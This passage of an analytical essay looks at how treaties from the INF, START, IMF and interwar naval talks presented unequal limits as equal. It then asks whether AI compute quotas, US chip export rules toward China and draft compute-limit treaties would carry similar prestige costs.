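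No published experiment appears to vary whether a treaty's limits are equal or unequal. Recent experiments on related treaties have varied the messages people hear about them. *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) tested cues from political elites in NATO countries. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* tested how official criticism of the treaty banning nuclear weapons affected the views of 1,219 Americans, and found that the criticism increased opposition. People who support a treaty in principle might therefore stop supporting it after a campaign against its terms.

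A suitable experiment would tell every respondent that, without a treaty, their country would have 400 missiles and its rival 1,000. Each respondent would then read one of five treaties and say whether their government should sign it.

| Version | Own limit | Rival's limit | How the treaty sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1,000 | A ratio of three to five, which the rival demanded |
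| B | 600 | 1,000 | The same ratio, which the respondent's government proposed |
| C | 600 | 1,000 | Two separate binding declarations, with no ratio |
| D | 600 | 1,000 | One formula that applies to both countries |
| E | 1,000 | 1,000 | A common ceiling, of which the country can afford only 600 |

All five versions would leave the country with 600 missiles and the rival with 1,000. If B, C or D were much more popular than A, the military balance could not explain the difference. The gap between A and B would measure resentment of a demand, and the gap between B and C would measure dislike of a published ratio. Version E is harder to interpret, because a common ceiling also lets the country build more if it becomes richer. The researchers could reduce this problem by telling respondents that the treaty would expire before the country could afford more missiles.

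To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions, the researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 2,000 in all, which is fewer than Gottfried and Trager surveyed. A second sample could read the same five treaties with AI chips in place of missiles. Finding enough serving officials would be much harder, and censorship would probably prevent the researchers from running the experiment in China, where its results would matter most.

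## Treaty clauses that present unequal limits as equal

Several treaties set the same numerical limit for both parties but leave them with quite different forces. Negotiators have tried such wording for decades. It helped the superpowers agree on missiles, and a related device helped 44 governments agree on the International Monetary Fund. Britain tried something similar with Japan in 1934 and 1935 and failed, although the diplomats who designed the offer knew that Japan resented the unequal naval ratio. Nobody has run an experiment that keeps an unequal limit fixed and changes only its wording.

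### Equal end points and common ceilings

Two parties can accept the same final number even if one has to give up far more to reach it. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to own no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To reach zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

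The equal end point alone did not persuade Moscow. Soviet leaders rejected zero as one-sided when President Reagan first proposed it in November 1981. At that time the Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles in service, and the American ones meant to counter them were only planned. By 1987 the American missiles were in Western Europe, so both sides had missiles to destroy, and Mikhail Gorbachev was in power.

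A common ceiling can be unequal in practice because one party may be unable or unwilling to reach it. The 2010 New START treaty let each side deploy 700 long-range missiles and bombers. When it took effect in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed and Russia had 521. The United States therefore had to remove 182, while Russia was allowed to add 179 but never came close to doing so. Under SALT II, the United States insisted on the right to equal numbers and then stayed below the ceilings.

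An unused right to build lets a government tell its public that it has not accepted a lower limit than the other side. It also lets the government build more later if it finds the money. The richer side has to accept that risk when it agrees to an equal limit, unless the limit is zero.

### Counting rules and omissions

New START set the same limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for the United States and Russia. A missile counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, but a bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Ten B-52 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each could therefore deliver 200 warheads but counted as 10. The rule had a military rationale, since neither country kept its bombers loaded in peacetime and bombers are too slow for a surprise attack. But it meant that both countries could report 1,550 warheads and be able to deliver very different numbers.

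START I, which the superpowers signed in July 1991, went much further, limiting each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Cameron, in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), argues that although these limits were equal, the United States won most of the important disputes. One of these disputes was over how to count bombers that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The negotiators gave the two countries different counting rules, which brought their totals close together on paper.

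| Cruise missiles on bombers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers eligible for the special rule | 150 | 180 |
| Missiles counted per bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Missiles counted in all | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Missiles each bomber could carry | 20 | 16 |
| Missiles these bombers could carry in all | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| Likely deployment | about 3,000 | about 1,600 |

The Soviet allowance was almost as large as the American one, but the Soviet Union could not afford to fill it. According to an internal Soviet analysis, the country "would never be able" to deploy its full allowance and the Americans understood this.

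START I's totals also left out long-range cruise missiles on ships and submarines, in which the United States led. Soviet negotiators had wanted to ban these missiles, and later to cap them, but the Americans refused to include them. Instead, each government separately declared that it would deploy no more than 880 nuclear-armed ones. The declarations involved no inspections, and the missiles did not count toward the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads. Two months after signing, the United States took its nuclear-armed ones out of routine service, so the omission did less harm than Moscow had feared.

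Another clause limited each side to 1,540 warheads on very large missiles. It constrained only the Soviet Union, which was the only side with such missiles and had to scrap half of its 308. When Reagan's advisers discussed limits of this type in October 1987, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

Although the two sides had a common limit of 6,000, Soviet analysts calculated that the final rules allowed the United States to deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380, an American lead of 13 per cent. American officials had earlier expected about 9,500 American warheads and 7,000 Soviet ones, a lead of 36 per cent.

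Gorbachev complained to James Baker, the American secretary of state, that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own. Yet at the summit where he signed START I, he spoke of "military parity" and "equality". Cameron thinks this language helped him save face, both at home and with the Americans. But Gorbachev signed for other reasons. He thought a lead in warheads meant little when each side could destroy the other, and his economy was collapsing. In the summer of 1991 he was hoping for aid from the rich democracies, which were about to meet in London.

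### A formula that produced the agreed answer

Negotiators can also avoid an openly political ranking by using a formula to set each country's number. The founders of the International Monetary Fund did this for members' quotas at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference. A member's quota determined how much it paid in, how much it could borrow and most of its votes.

The American economist Raymond Mikesell wrote the formula for IMF quotas, and Buira's *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund* quotes his account. In April 1943 his superior at the Treasury, Harry Dexter White, asked him for a formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. White let him choose the weights but specified the results. The United States was to have a quota of about 2.9 billion dollars, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union just less than Britain, and China somewhat less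 than that. President Roosevelt and the secretary of state had already agreed on this order.

Mikesell arrived at

Q = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V)(1 + X/Y),

where Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. He confessed to using "a certain amount of freedom" in his estimates to get the quotas White wanted.

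A simpler formula shows how much freedom the weights allow. Suppose country A has an output of 100 and trade of 40, and country B has an output of 30 and trade of 28. If the quota depends only on output, B gets 30 per cent of A's quota. If it depends only on trade, B gets 70 per cent. Suppose the negotiators have privately settled on 50 per cent. They give output a weight w and trade a weight 1 − w, and solve

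30w + 28(1 − w) = ½ × [100w + 40(1 − w)],

which gives w = 2/7. A's quota is then about 57 and B's about 29. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and nothing in it reveals that the answer came first.

When the quota committee at Bretton Woods asked Mikesell to explain his figures, he gave what he called a rambling twenty-minute seminar and did not disclose the formula. He believed the delegates could tell that the process was "more political than scientific". The conference changed some of the numbers but kept White's ranking, with $2,750 million for the United States, $1,300 million for Britain, $1,200 million for the Soviet Union and $550 million for China. France, which ranked below China, protested.

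The delegates could accept the formula without believing it, because it gave them a reason for the numbers that they could repeat at home, and most of them wanted a fund they could borrow from. A smaller quota also meant a smaller payment, whereas a state limited to fewer warships saves money only through lower naval spending.

As a gesture to formal equality, the IMF's founders also gave every member 250 "basic votes" regardless of size. These made up 12.4 per cent of the votes of the countries at Bretton Woods. The number stayed at 250 per member as quotas grew, and by about 2001 basic votes had fallen to 2.1 per cent of the total, even though 135 more countries had joined.

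### Britain offers Japan programmes instead of ratios

By the summer of 1934, British officials expected Japan to reject another naval ratio. In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Hall (1982) reconstructs their planned alternative from government papers. John Simon, the foreign secretary, suggested conceding "equality of status" to Japan, as the powers had done for Germany in 1932. Japan would then announce limits it had already negotiated with the other powers, as if it had chosen them on its own.

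Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's naval negotiator, had used such declarations in 1930 and 1931 in a dispute between France and Italy over parity, and he took up the idea enthusiastically. A ministerial committee adopted it in October 1934. Under the plan, the powers would recognise one another's equal status, agree on maximum sizes for ships, and each declare its own building programme. Japan's programme would have to be broadly compatible with the existing ratio.

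Suppose the American fleet is 1,000,000 tons and the Japanese fleet 600,000. The United States declares that it will build another 200,000 tons of ships, and Japan declares 120,000. The treaty contains no ratio, but the fleets will end at 1,200,000 and 720,000 tons, so Japan will still have 60 per cent of the American tonnage.

Simon presented the plan on 7 November, although Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador, had already dismissed such an arrangement as "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". The *Daily Herald* printed a leaked account of the plan the same day. On 19 November Matsudaira replied that Japan could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios".

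Two days later Matsudaira explained what Japan might accept. It would discuss renewing the freeze on Pacific fortifications and would consider giving notice of new ships, but it would not contract to keep a smaller navy than Britain's or America's. He personally believed that if the others accepted a common upper limit without reservation, Japan would choose not to build up to it. Britain wanted a promise of roughly this. It could hardly plan its fleet around an ambassador's belief, especially as the Japanese navy was already designing battleships far above the treaty's size limit.

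At the end of November Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the British cabinet's naval committee to improve the offer. The declarations would no longer be treaty obligations, and Japan could begin to close the gap in ships with Britain, slowly until 1942 and much faster after that. Officials called this plan the "sloping line". The Japanese delegates discussed its details without instructions from Tokyo, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty.

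This is weaker evidence than it looks that wording was never the real obstacle, because Tokyo had good reason to doubt that Britain could deliver the sloping line. Britain had not told the Americans about it, and both the British and the Japanese knew that Washington would reject any rise in Japan's share.

In July 1935 Britain's navy minister, Bolton Eyres-Monsell, told parliament that Britain was giving up naval ratios because some countries found them wounding to their national pride. Under the new plan, described in the press report *Naval Rivalry*, each power would declare its programme for about 1937 to 1942. The declarations would not be contracts, but the powers would agree on the figures beforehand. Lord Londonderry told the House of Lords that a government would have to give at least a year's notice before changing its programme, according to United Press Association's *Naval Limitations*.

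Naval circles in Tokyo welcomed the end of ratios, and *Welcomed by Japan* (1935), a report in New Zealand's Dominion, suggested that Japan would gladly support the disclosure of building programmes. On 18 October Japan rejected the British plan. It was evidently willing to disclose a programme it had chosen for itself, but not to agree on one with its rivals.

### The treaty of 1936

The last naval conference met in London from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936, according to the US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan again demanded a common upper limit. It was willing to let Britain exceed the limit because of Britain's "greater responsibilities", but insisted on parity with the United States.

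That offer suggests Japan did not object to a lower rank as such, since it would then have objected to a higher British number too. The exception for Britain fits a military motive better, because Japan's admirals expected to fight the United States. It could also fit a rivalry for status with the United States in particular, which had barred Japanese immigrants.

When Japan withdrew in January, its spokesman said it neither wanted nor intended to match Britain and the United States in naval building, according to the press report *Naval Policy*. He also complained that the Washington ratio was unfair and that American building was causing uneasiness in Japan.

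The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without Japan on 25 March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each type of ship, but not the total size of each country's navy. New battleships could be no larger than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 14 inches. The signatories also had to tell one another each year what they planned to build, which France had proposed in place of Britain's longer declarations. Britain and the United States confirmed their parity in separate letters.

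The limit on guns would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937, and Japan did not. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose its plans, the signatories raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons, but they still underestimated the *Yamato* class by almost 20,000 tons.

### Can wording change a refusal?

Craigie had believed his plan could work only if the people controlling Japanese naval policy were "moderates", who wanted a higher ratio purely for prestige. If they were "extremists", no formula would satisfy them. Nobody in London knew for certain which group was stronger. By late 1934 the navy minister had forced out many of the moderates, and their replacements wanted the ships themselves.

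The missile treaties support Craigie's view. A limit of zero was as equal in 1981 as it was in 1987, but Moscow accepted it only after its leader and the forces in Europe had changed. Both governments spoke of stability throughout the START talks, while Soviet concessions grew as the Soviet economy declined. Cameron concludes that the concept of stability had little independent influence on the outcome and that the Americans won because they could hold out longer.

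In an older example, Britain had been the leading naval power for more than a century when it accepted equality with the United States. Hall argues that the word "parity" let Britain give up supremacy gracefully, with little friction and almost without recognising it. But Britain could not afford to outbuild the Americans, so it too had reason to want the agreement.

The equality declaration of December 1932 comes closest to showing that wording can change a refusal. It brought Germany back to the disarmament conference with its limits unchanged, but Germany had agreed only to talk. Flattering language seems to make it easier for a willing government to sign, but these cases do not show it making an unwilling one sign. There are only a few cases, however, and a government can be divided. An offer of equal status might have helped more in 1930, when Japan's Prime Minister Hamaguchi was fighting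 his own naval staff over the London treaty and could have used another argument.

How well a clause hides unequal limits also depends on what its readers know. A reader could find the American lead in START I only by knowing how many missiles a B-52 could carry. But Japanese newspapers had been printing the 5:5:3 ratio for more than a decade, and any reader could have compared the declared programmes with it.

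Some governments want the ratio stated openly. In June 1935 Simon opened the naval talks with Germany by explaining why ratios were impractical, and Joachim von Ribbentrop, the chief German delegate, demanded that Britain recognise the 35 per cent ratio before they discussed anything else. Germany had no reason to hide the ratio, because it allowed about 400,000 tons of warships of all types, compared with 108,000 under Versailles.

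### Later quarrels and lost precision

A clause can protect a party's prestige without being vague. The INF Treaty set a clear limit of zero for both sides, and the unequal cuts this required did not destroy the treaty. Russia later complained that its neighbours could own missiles it could not, and the United States withdrew in 2019 on the grounds that Russia had built a banned missile. The 1932 declaration was vague, and the parties were arguing over its meaning within months.

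Leaving an issue out of a treaty can also cause disputes years later. Moscow wanted START I to restrict missile defences, but settled for a unilateral statement that it might leave the treaty if the United States abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States did so in 2002, and Russia renounced START II, the next treaty in the series. Since New START, Russia has insisted that any successor cover missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. Cameron sees this as an attempt to win back what Gorbachev conceded.

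The International Monetary Fund has had the longest dispute, over its members' quotas. According to Buira, the Fund kept using an adjusted version of Mikesell's formula alongside four others, with some discretion over which to apply. In 1999 Belgium's quota was 52 per cent larger than Brazil's, although Brazil's economy was about three times as large at market exchange rates. Members have sometimes dealt with rivalry by awarding identical quotas. Germany and Japan received the same quota when Japan's economy was twice as large, and China's quota later matched Canada's exactly. The Bretton Woods Committee, a group that supports the Fund, reports that members still disagree about whether a larger share should reward the "right" sort of contribution.

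These arguments have not broken up the Fund, perhaps because members can revise the quotas without leaving. Parties to an arms treaty with fixed limits cannot do the same unless the treaty includes a procedure for revising the limits.

Each method of disguise also loses some precision. START I's counting rules were exact enough for inspectors to apply, but the official American total would have been more than 2,000 warheads too low. Britain's declarations would have stated real tonnages, but a government could have changed them on a year's notice. That was still a useful warning, because a battleship took about four years to build. The 1936 treaty lost even more precision, because it did not limit how many ships its signatories could build, and the country whose programme they most needed to know about had not signed.

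## Whether computing power carries the prestige of warships or warheads

Japanese newspaper readers could resent the 5:5:3 ratio partly because they knew what a battleship was. Few people have seen inside an AI data centre, and hardly anyone could say how many chips their country owns. If the public attaches little prestige to compute, a quota on it might cause less offence than naval ratios and launcher totals did. Nobody has offered a government such a quota, but China has had to decide how much it cared about its place in a world ranking of supercomputers and how to respond when the United States offered it second-rate AI chips.

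### What battleships and missiles had that chips lack

Governments deliberately showed off their battleships. In December 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt sent sixteen American battleships, painted white, on a fourteen-month voyage around the world. Yearbooks such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* listed every navy's vessels, so readers could compare fleets. British shipyards began building two dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of battleship, for Brazil before France, Italy or Russia had started one. Argentina and Chile then ordered their own, for protection against their neighbours as well as for prestige.

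Nuclear weapons are harder to see than warships, but the superpowers wrote their launcher totals into treaties, and the five states that the NPT allows to have the bomb are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, said in 1988 that his country would not have its international standing without its nuclear weapons and satellites. Yet China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades, while the superpowers had tens of thousands. Having the bomb at all seems to have mattered more to China than how many warheads it had.

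China was less relaxed about a formal comparison. When the United States pressed it in 2020 to join arms talks with Russia, China's chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said his country would gladly take part if the Americans first cut their arsenal to its level. Both this offer and Saito's in 1934 to discard half the Japanese navy were safe to make because nobody expected the other side to agree.

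| Feature | Battleships, 1922 | Strategic missiles, 1972 | AI compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public visibility | Fleet reviews and port visits | Parades and tests, but hidden silos | Plain buildings, visible from satellites |
| Ease of counting | Easy, by ship or ton | Fairly easy, by launcher | Hard, with disputed units |
| Known league table | Naval yearbooks | Launcher totals in the press | Top500 list, which omits most AI centres |
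| Link to great-power membership | Five signatories at Washington | Five recognised nuclear-weapon states | None yet |
| Owner | State | State | Mostly companies |
| Useful life | At least 20 years | Decades | About five years |

The last two rows weaken the comparison less than they seem to. Private property can carry national prestige, as ocean liners did before 1914. After German liners took the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, the British government lent Cunard 2.6 million pounds in 1903 to build two faster ones. The navy also wanted to be able to arm these ships in wartime, so they were dual-use as well as private. Rapid ageing does not prevent a race for rank either. When Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and the rivalry with Germany intensified.

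American officials already describe privately made chips as a national achievement. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, used the dull name "advanced computing commodities" for them in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By November the bureau had changed its language, and a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), called the United States "the global leader" in the field.

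Computing power has no exclusive club of states, which may be a bigger difference, but a government can create one. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for buying American AI chips. It put eighteen close partners in the top tier and capped purchases for most other countries, with a standard cap of about 50,000 leading chips over three years. Polish ministers protested Poland's exclusion from the top tier, which included Germany and France. Poland was far from buying 50,000 such chips, so they were probably objecting to the lower tier itself, or to the impression it would make on investors. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025, before the caps took effect.

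### A ranking that China stopped entering

Computing's closest equivalent to a naval yearbook is the Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers published every June and November since 1993. It ranks machines by how quickly they solve a huge set of linear equations, and entry is voluntary. A Chinese machine first took the top place in 2010, and Chinese machines led every list from 2013 to 2017. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* reports that by 2017 China also had more machines on the list than the United States, 202 to 143. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, recalls in Flanders-China's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that countries saw a place in the top ten as "a trophy a country had to boast about".

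China then stopped competing for the top place in the supercomputer rankings. In the South China Morning Post's 2022 article *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of "trade frictions" with the United States. The US government had put at least twelve Chinese supercomputing organisations on an export blacklist. By then, China had completed prototypes of three exascale machines, which can perform at least a quintillion calculations per second.

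After a visit to Beijing, Dongarra told Ling, in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that Chinese scientists seemed "quite proud of the machines they have". He speculated that if China took first place, the United States might restrict technology further. China left its exascale machines off its own national top-100 list too, and insideHPC (2025) reports that most observers blamed the same fear of sanctions. Accounts date China's withdrawal from the Top500 anywhere from 2017 to 2023, probably because it held back its fastest machines first and let older ones drop off the list gradually.

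China apparently could have topped a visible international computing ranking but chose not to enter. It evidently valued access to foreign technology more than recognition. This is good evidence that it will accept a lower public rank in computing when it gains something practical. But it gave up less than a signatory to an unequal treaty would. It kept its machines and could rejoin the ranking at any time, and specialists already knew from Chinese research papers roughly what it had.

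In June 2026 China returned, and its LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen went straight to first place. LineShine was 22 per cent faster on the main test than El Capitan, which the United States uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. Addison Snell, who heads a supercomputing research firm, said in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition but not by the machine's speed.

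LineShine runs on Chinese processors, so China had less to lose from American retaliation than when its supercomputers needed Intel's. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California suspected that China had a more practical aim, to convince the world that export controls were useless. China could have had both motives. It seems to want this kind of recognition when seeking it carries little risk.

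LineShine's first place on the TOP500 list reflected little strength in AI. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) also gives results for a test that, like AI, uses less precise arithmetic. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. About 8,000 H100 chips could match LineShine's result at their rated speed, or perhaps 20,000 at the efficiency large machines usually reach. Huawei's Horinger centre has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s but is not on the list. Goodrich thought LineShine would not even make the top five if the big American cloud companies entered their systems.

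*Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, celebrated LineShine's keeping first place in November. Further down, the article noted that China had 18 machines on the list and the United States 163, a ratio of about 9 to 1, which is close to some estimates of the American lead in AI compute. Holding first place apparently made it easy for Xinhua to publish an unfavourable total, though its readers may have known that China enters few of its machines, and nobody had asked Beijing to formally accept the ratio.

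China also publishes its own national totals. In 2023 the government set a target of more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, and officials have often described the country's total as the second largest in the world. Beijing evidently accepts second place by a measure it chose. That broader measure makes the American lead look smaller, so it is unclear whether officials would be as comfortable with a count that a rival drew up.

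### Chips, models and what models achieve

A compute quota would limit the chips a country owns, but Chinese pride in AI has mostly been about other things. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's best public model. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The head of a famous Chinese video game studio called DeepSeek's work an achievement that could affect the nation's destiny, and in February Xi Jinping invited the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

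Much of the admiration came from how little compute DeepSeek had used. The company reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips that had been slowed down to meet American export rules, and it put the cost of the final training run at about 5.6 million dollars. A government with a low compute quota could also claim prestige for its ingenuity, a clear case of what Larson and Shevchenko call social creativity. But Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The claim would also be harder to make if Chinese models fell far behind.

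What a model does can matter more than who has the best model. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in Wuzhen, China, and hardly anyone asked how many chips the program needed. The Chinese authorities stopped live video coverage of the match, perhaps to avoid public embarrassment, although they were also blocking Google's services at the time.

When people have taken pride in chips themselves, they have been proud of making them. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor while Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary in charge of export controls, was visiting China. Chinese internet users made mock advertisements that presented her as Huawei's brand ambassador. Shenzhen officials likewise promoted LineShine as proof of self-reliance "across the entire stack", according to the market research firm Jon Peddie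 Research.

A limit on how many chips China could own might therefore hurt its pride less than a limit on how many it could make. Iran makes a similar distinction when it treats its ability to enrich uranium as a national achievement. Production limits would still tempt negotiators, because inspectors can watch a few chip factories more easily than thousands of data centres.

### The "fourth best" chip

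The H20 was a weak AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with export rules. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then explained the decision on CNBC. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reports that he said China would not get America's best chips, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", but would get the fourth best, to keep it using American technology.

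He also said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to that technology. The word has strong cultural undertones in China, as Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* points out. The first of the unequal treaties followed a war over Britain's opium trade.

The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had found the remarks "insulting" and had discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to a summary in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, three powerful agencies took part: the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry. If the report is right, a slight about rank was one reason China refused chips that its companies wanted. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and one of them, quoted by the technology site Fudzilla, treated the insult as secondary, saying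 that the speech gave regulators "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips.

The regulators had other reasons. On 31 July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems, including location tracking and the ability to shut chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. The worry had some basis, because American senators had proposed in May that exported AI chips be able to report their location. But it predated the H20, and Chinese companies had been buying large numbers of Nvidia chips for years.

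Support for Chinese manufacturers explains the timing about as well as the insult does. When Washington banned the H20 in April, Chinese companies began more serious tests of chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon. By the summer, regulators had more confidence in those chips for inference, and every H20 that a Chinese company did not buy left room for a Huawei sale.

Lutnick also revealed American intentions to Beijing when he said that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips and that the United States wanted it to keep relying on American ones. A Chinese official who felt no insult could reasonably have concluded that the sale was meant to slow Huawei down, and have advised against buying the chips.

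Beijing may have been bargaining too. Lutnick had linked the H20 sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio (2025), and China had little reason to look grateful for a weak chip when it might get a better one. Within six months the United States offered the H200, which is rated at more than six times the H20's speed. It might have done so anyway, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was lobbying hard for the sale and Trump had just held a summit with Xi.

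### Half as many H200s as the United States

The new offer of the H200 gave some indication of how much the insult had mattered. If wounded pride was the main obstacle, a much better chip offered without the taunts should have sold well, but if Beijing mostly wanted to protect Huawei and avoid depending on the United States, it would have restricted this chip too.

The January 2026 rule in effect set a published ratio by requiring exporters to certify that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and buyers had to show how they would screen remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated the intended ranking openly when it wrote that it wanted to ensure that China's capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of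 the United States".

The ratio applied to each chip model separately, so it was less generous than it looked. If American customers buy 1 million H200s and 4 million newer chips that are three times as fast, the American total is 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 million H200-equivalents. China may buy 500,000 H200s, which is half the American number for that model but less than 4 per cent of the American total.

American officials were keen to make the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve them faster. But Beijing was reluctant. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that when the bureau posted the rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

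By May the United States had approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

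The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. They were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the city did not have the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

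In mid-November the United States tightened its own rules, restricting remote access to advanced chips in third countries and requiring overseas data centres that served Chinese companies to identify their users. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, notes that this happened on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

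The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

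Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that the insult was not the main reason for its restrictions in 2025. It also restricted this far better chip, which came without an insult, and Reuters attributed its reluctance to fear of dependence on American technology. Beijing let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips could not match them, and steered companies to Chinese chips for inference. A desire to protect domestic industry explains that distinction more readily than a desire to defend national honour.

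Chinese companies showed little concern for status. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with the export rules. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. If the choice had been theirs alone, the companies would probably have bought as many H200s as they could get.

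The offer was still not a clean test of pride. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and a Chinese official could find the American inspections as demeaning as anything Lutnick said. The volume limit also seems not to have mattered in practice. Washington was prepared to approve as many as a million chips, up to 100,000 for each of ten licensed buyers. Beijing was considering fewer than 200,000, so it never had to decide whether to accept half.

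An export rule also does less damage to China's honour than a treaty would. Beijing could buy from Nvidia or build its own chips without endorsing the American lead, but it would have to sign a treaty quota, which would also apply to Huawei's chips.

### Fewer warships save money, fewer chips lose it

Governments pay for battleships out of taxes, so the naval treaty of 1922 saved Japan money that it badly needed. But companies buy AI chips because they expect to profit from them, so a state that accepted a low quota would lose sales and perhaps economic growth, even if no military danger ever arose. If compute let one economy grow by 3 per cent a year while a restricted rival grew by 2 per cent, the first would gain 22 per cent on the second in twenty years.

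A low limit on computing power could reduce a state's rank as well as its practical capabilities. Japan could accept fewer battleships and still hope to rise through trade and industry, as it did after 1945, but a state with too little compute might fall behind in industry, science and military strength all at once. Its leaders could refuse a low quota to protect their country's future standing, even if the public had no feelings about chips.

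Profit also makes a deal harder, as the earlier bargaining example shows. Each state there lost 8 units by racing, and a deal was possible if the loss of status was worth no more than 16 units. If most of the chips pay for themselves and each state loses only 2 units by racing, the bargaining range shrinks to 4 units. A status loss of 5 units would then prevent a compute treaty, while a naval treaty would still have been possible with a loss three times as large.

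Compute's contribution to growth is uncertain, and the investment could prove excessive. A race could also do harm that does not appear in company accounts. If both governments came to believe that faster AI development might cause an accident or a loss of control over the technology, they would have more to gain by stopping the race and could accept a larger loss of status in a deal.

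## How proposed AI compute limits would rank the parties

Two groups of researchers who fear dangerous AI have drafted treaties to limit compute. Each draft would cap the operations in a single training run at the same level for every country, so China would have the same limit as the United States. Neither draft contains anything like the 5:5:3 ratio of 1922, and neither would cap a country's stock of chips. The drafts would still rank countries by settling who governs AI and what each country may keep.

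### The same cap for everyone

Andrea Miotti and a co-author wrote the earlier draft in 2023. It would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. All states could join on the same terms, and members would review the limits at a yearly conference in Geneva.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require permission for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips at a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it.

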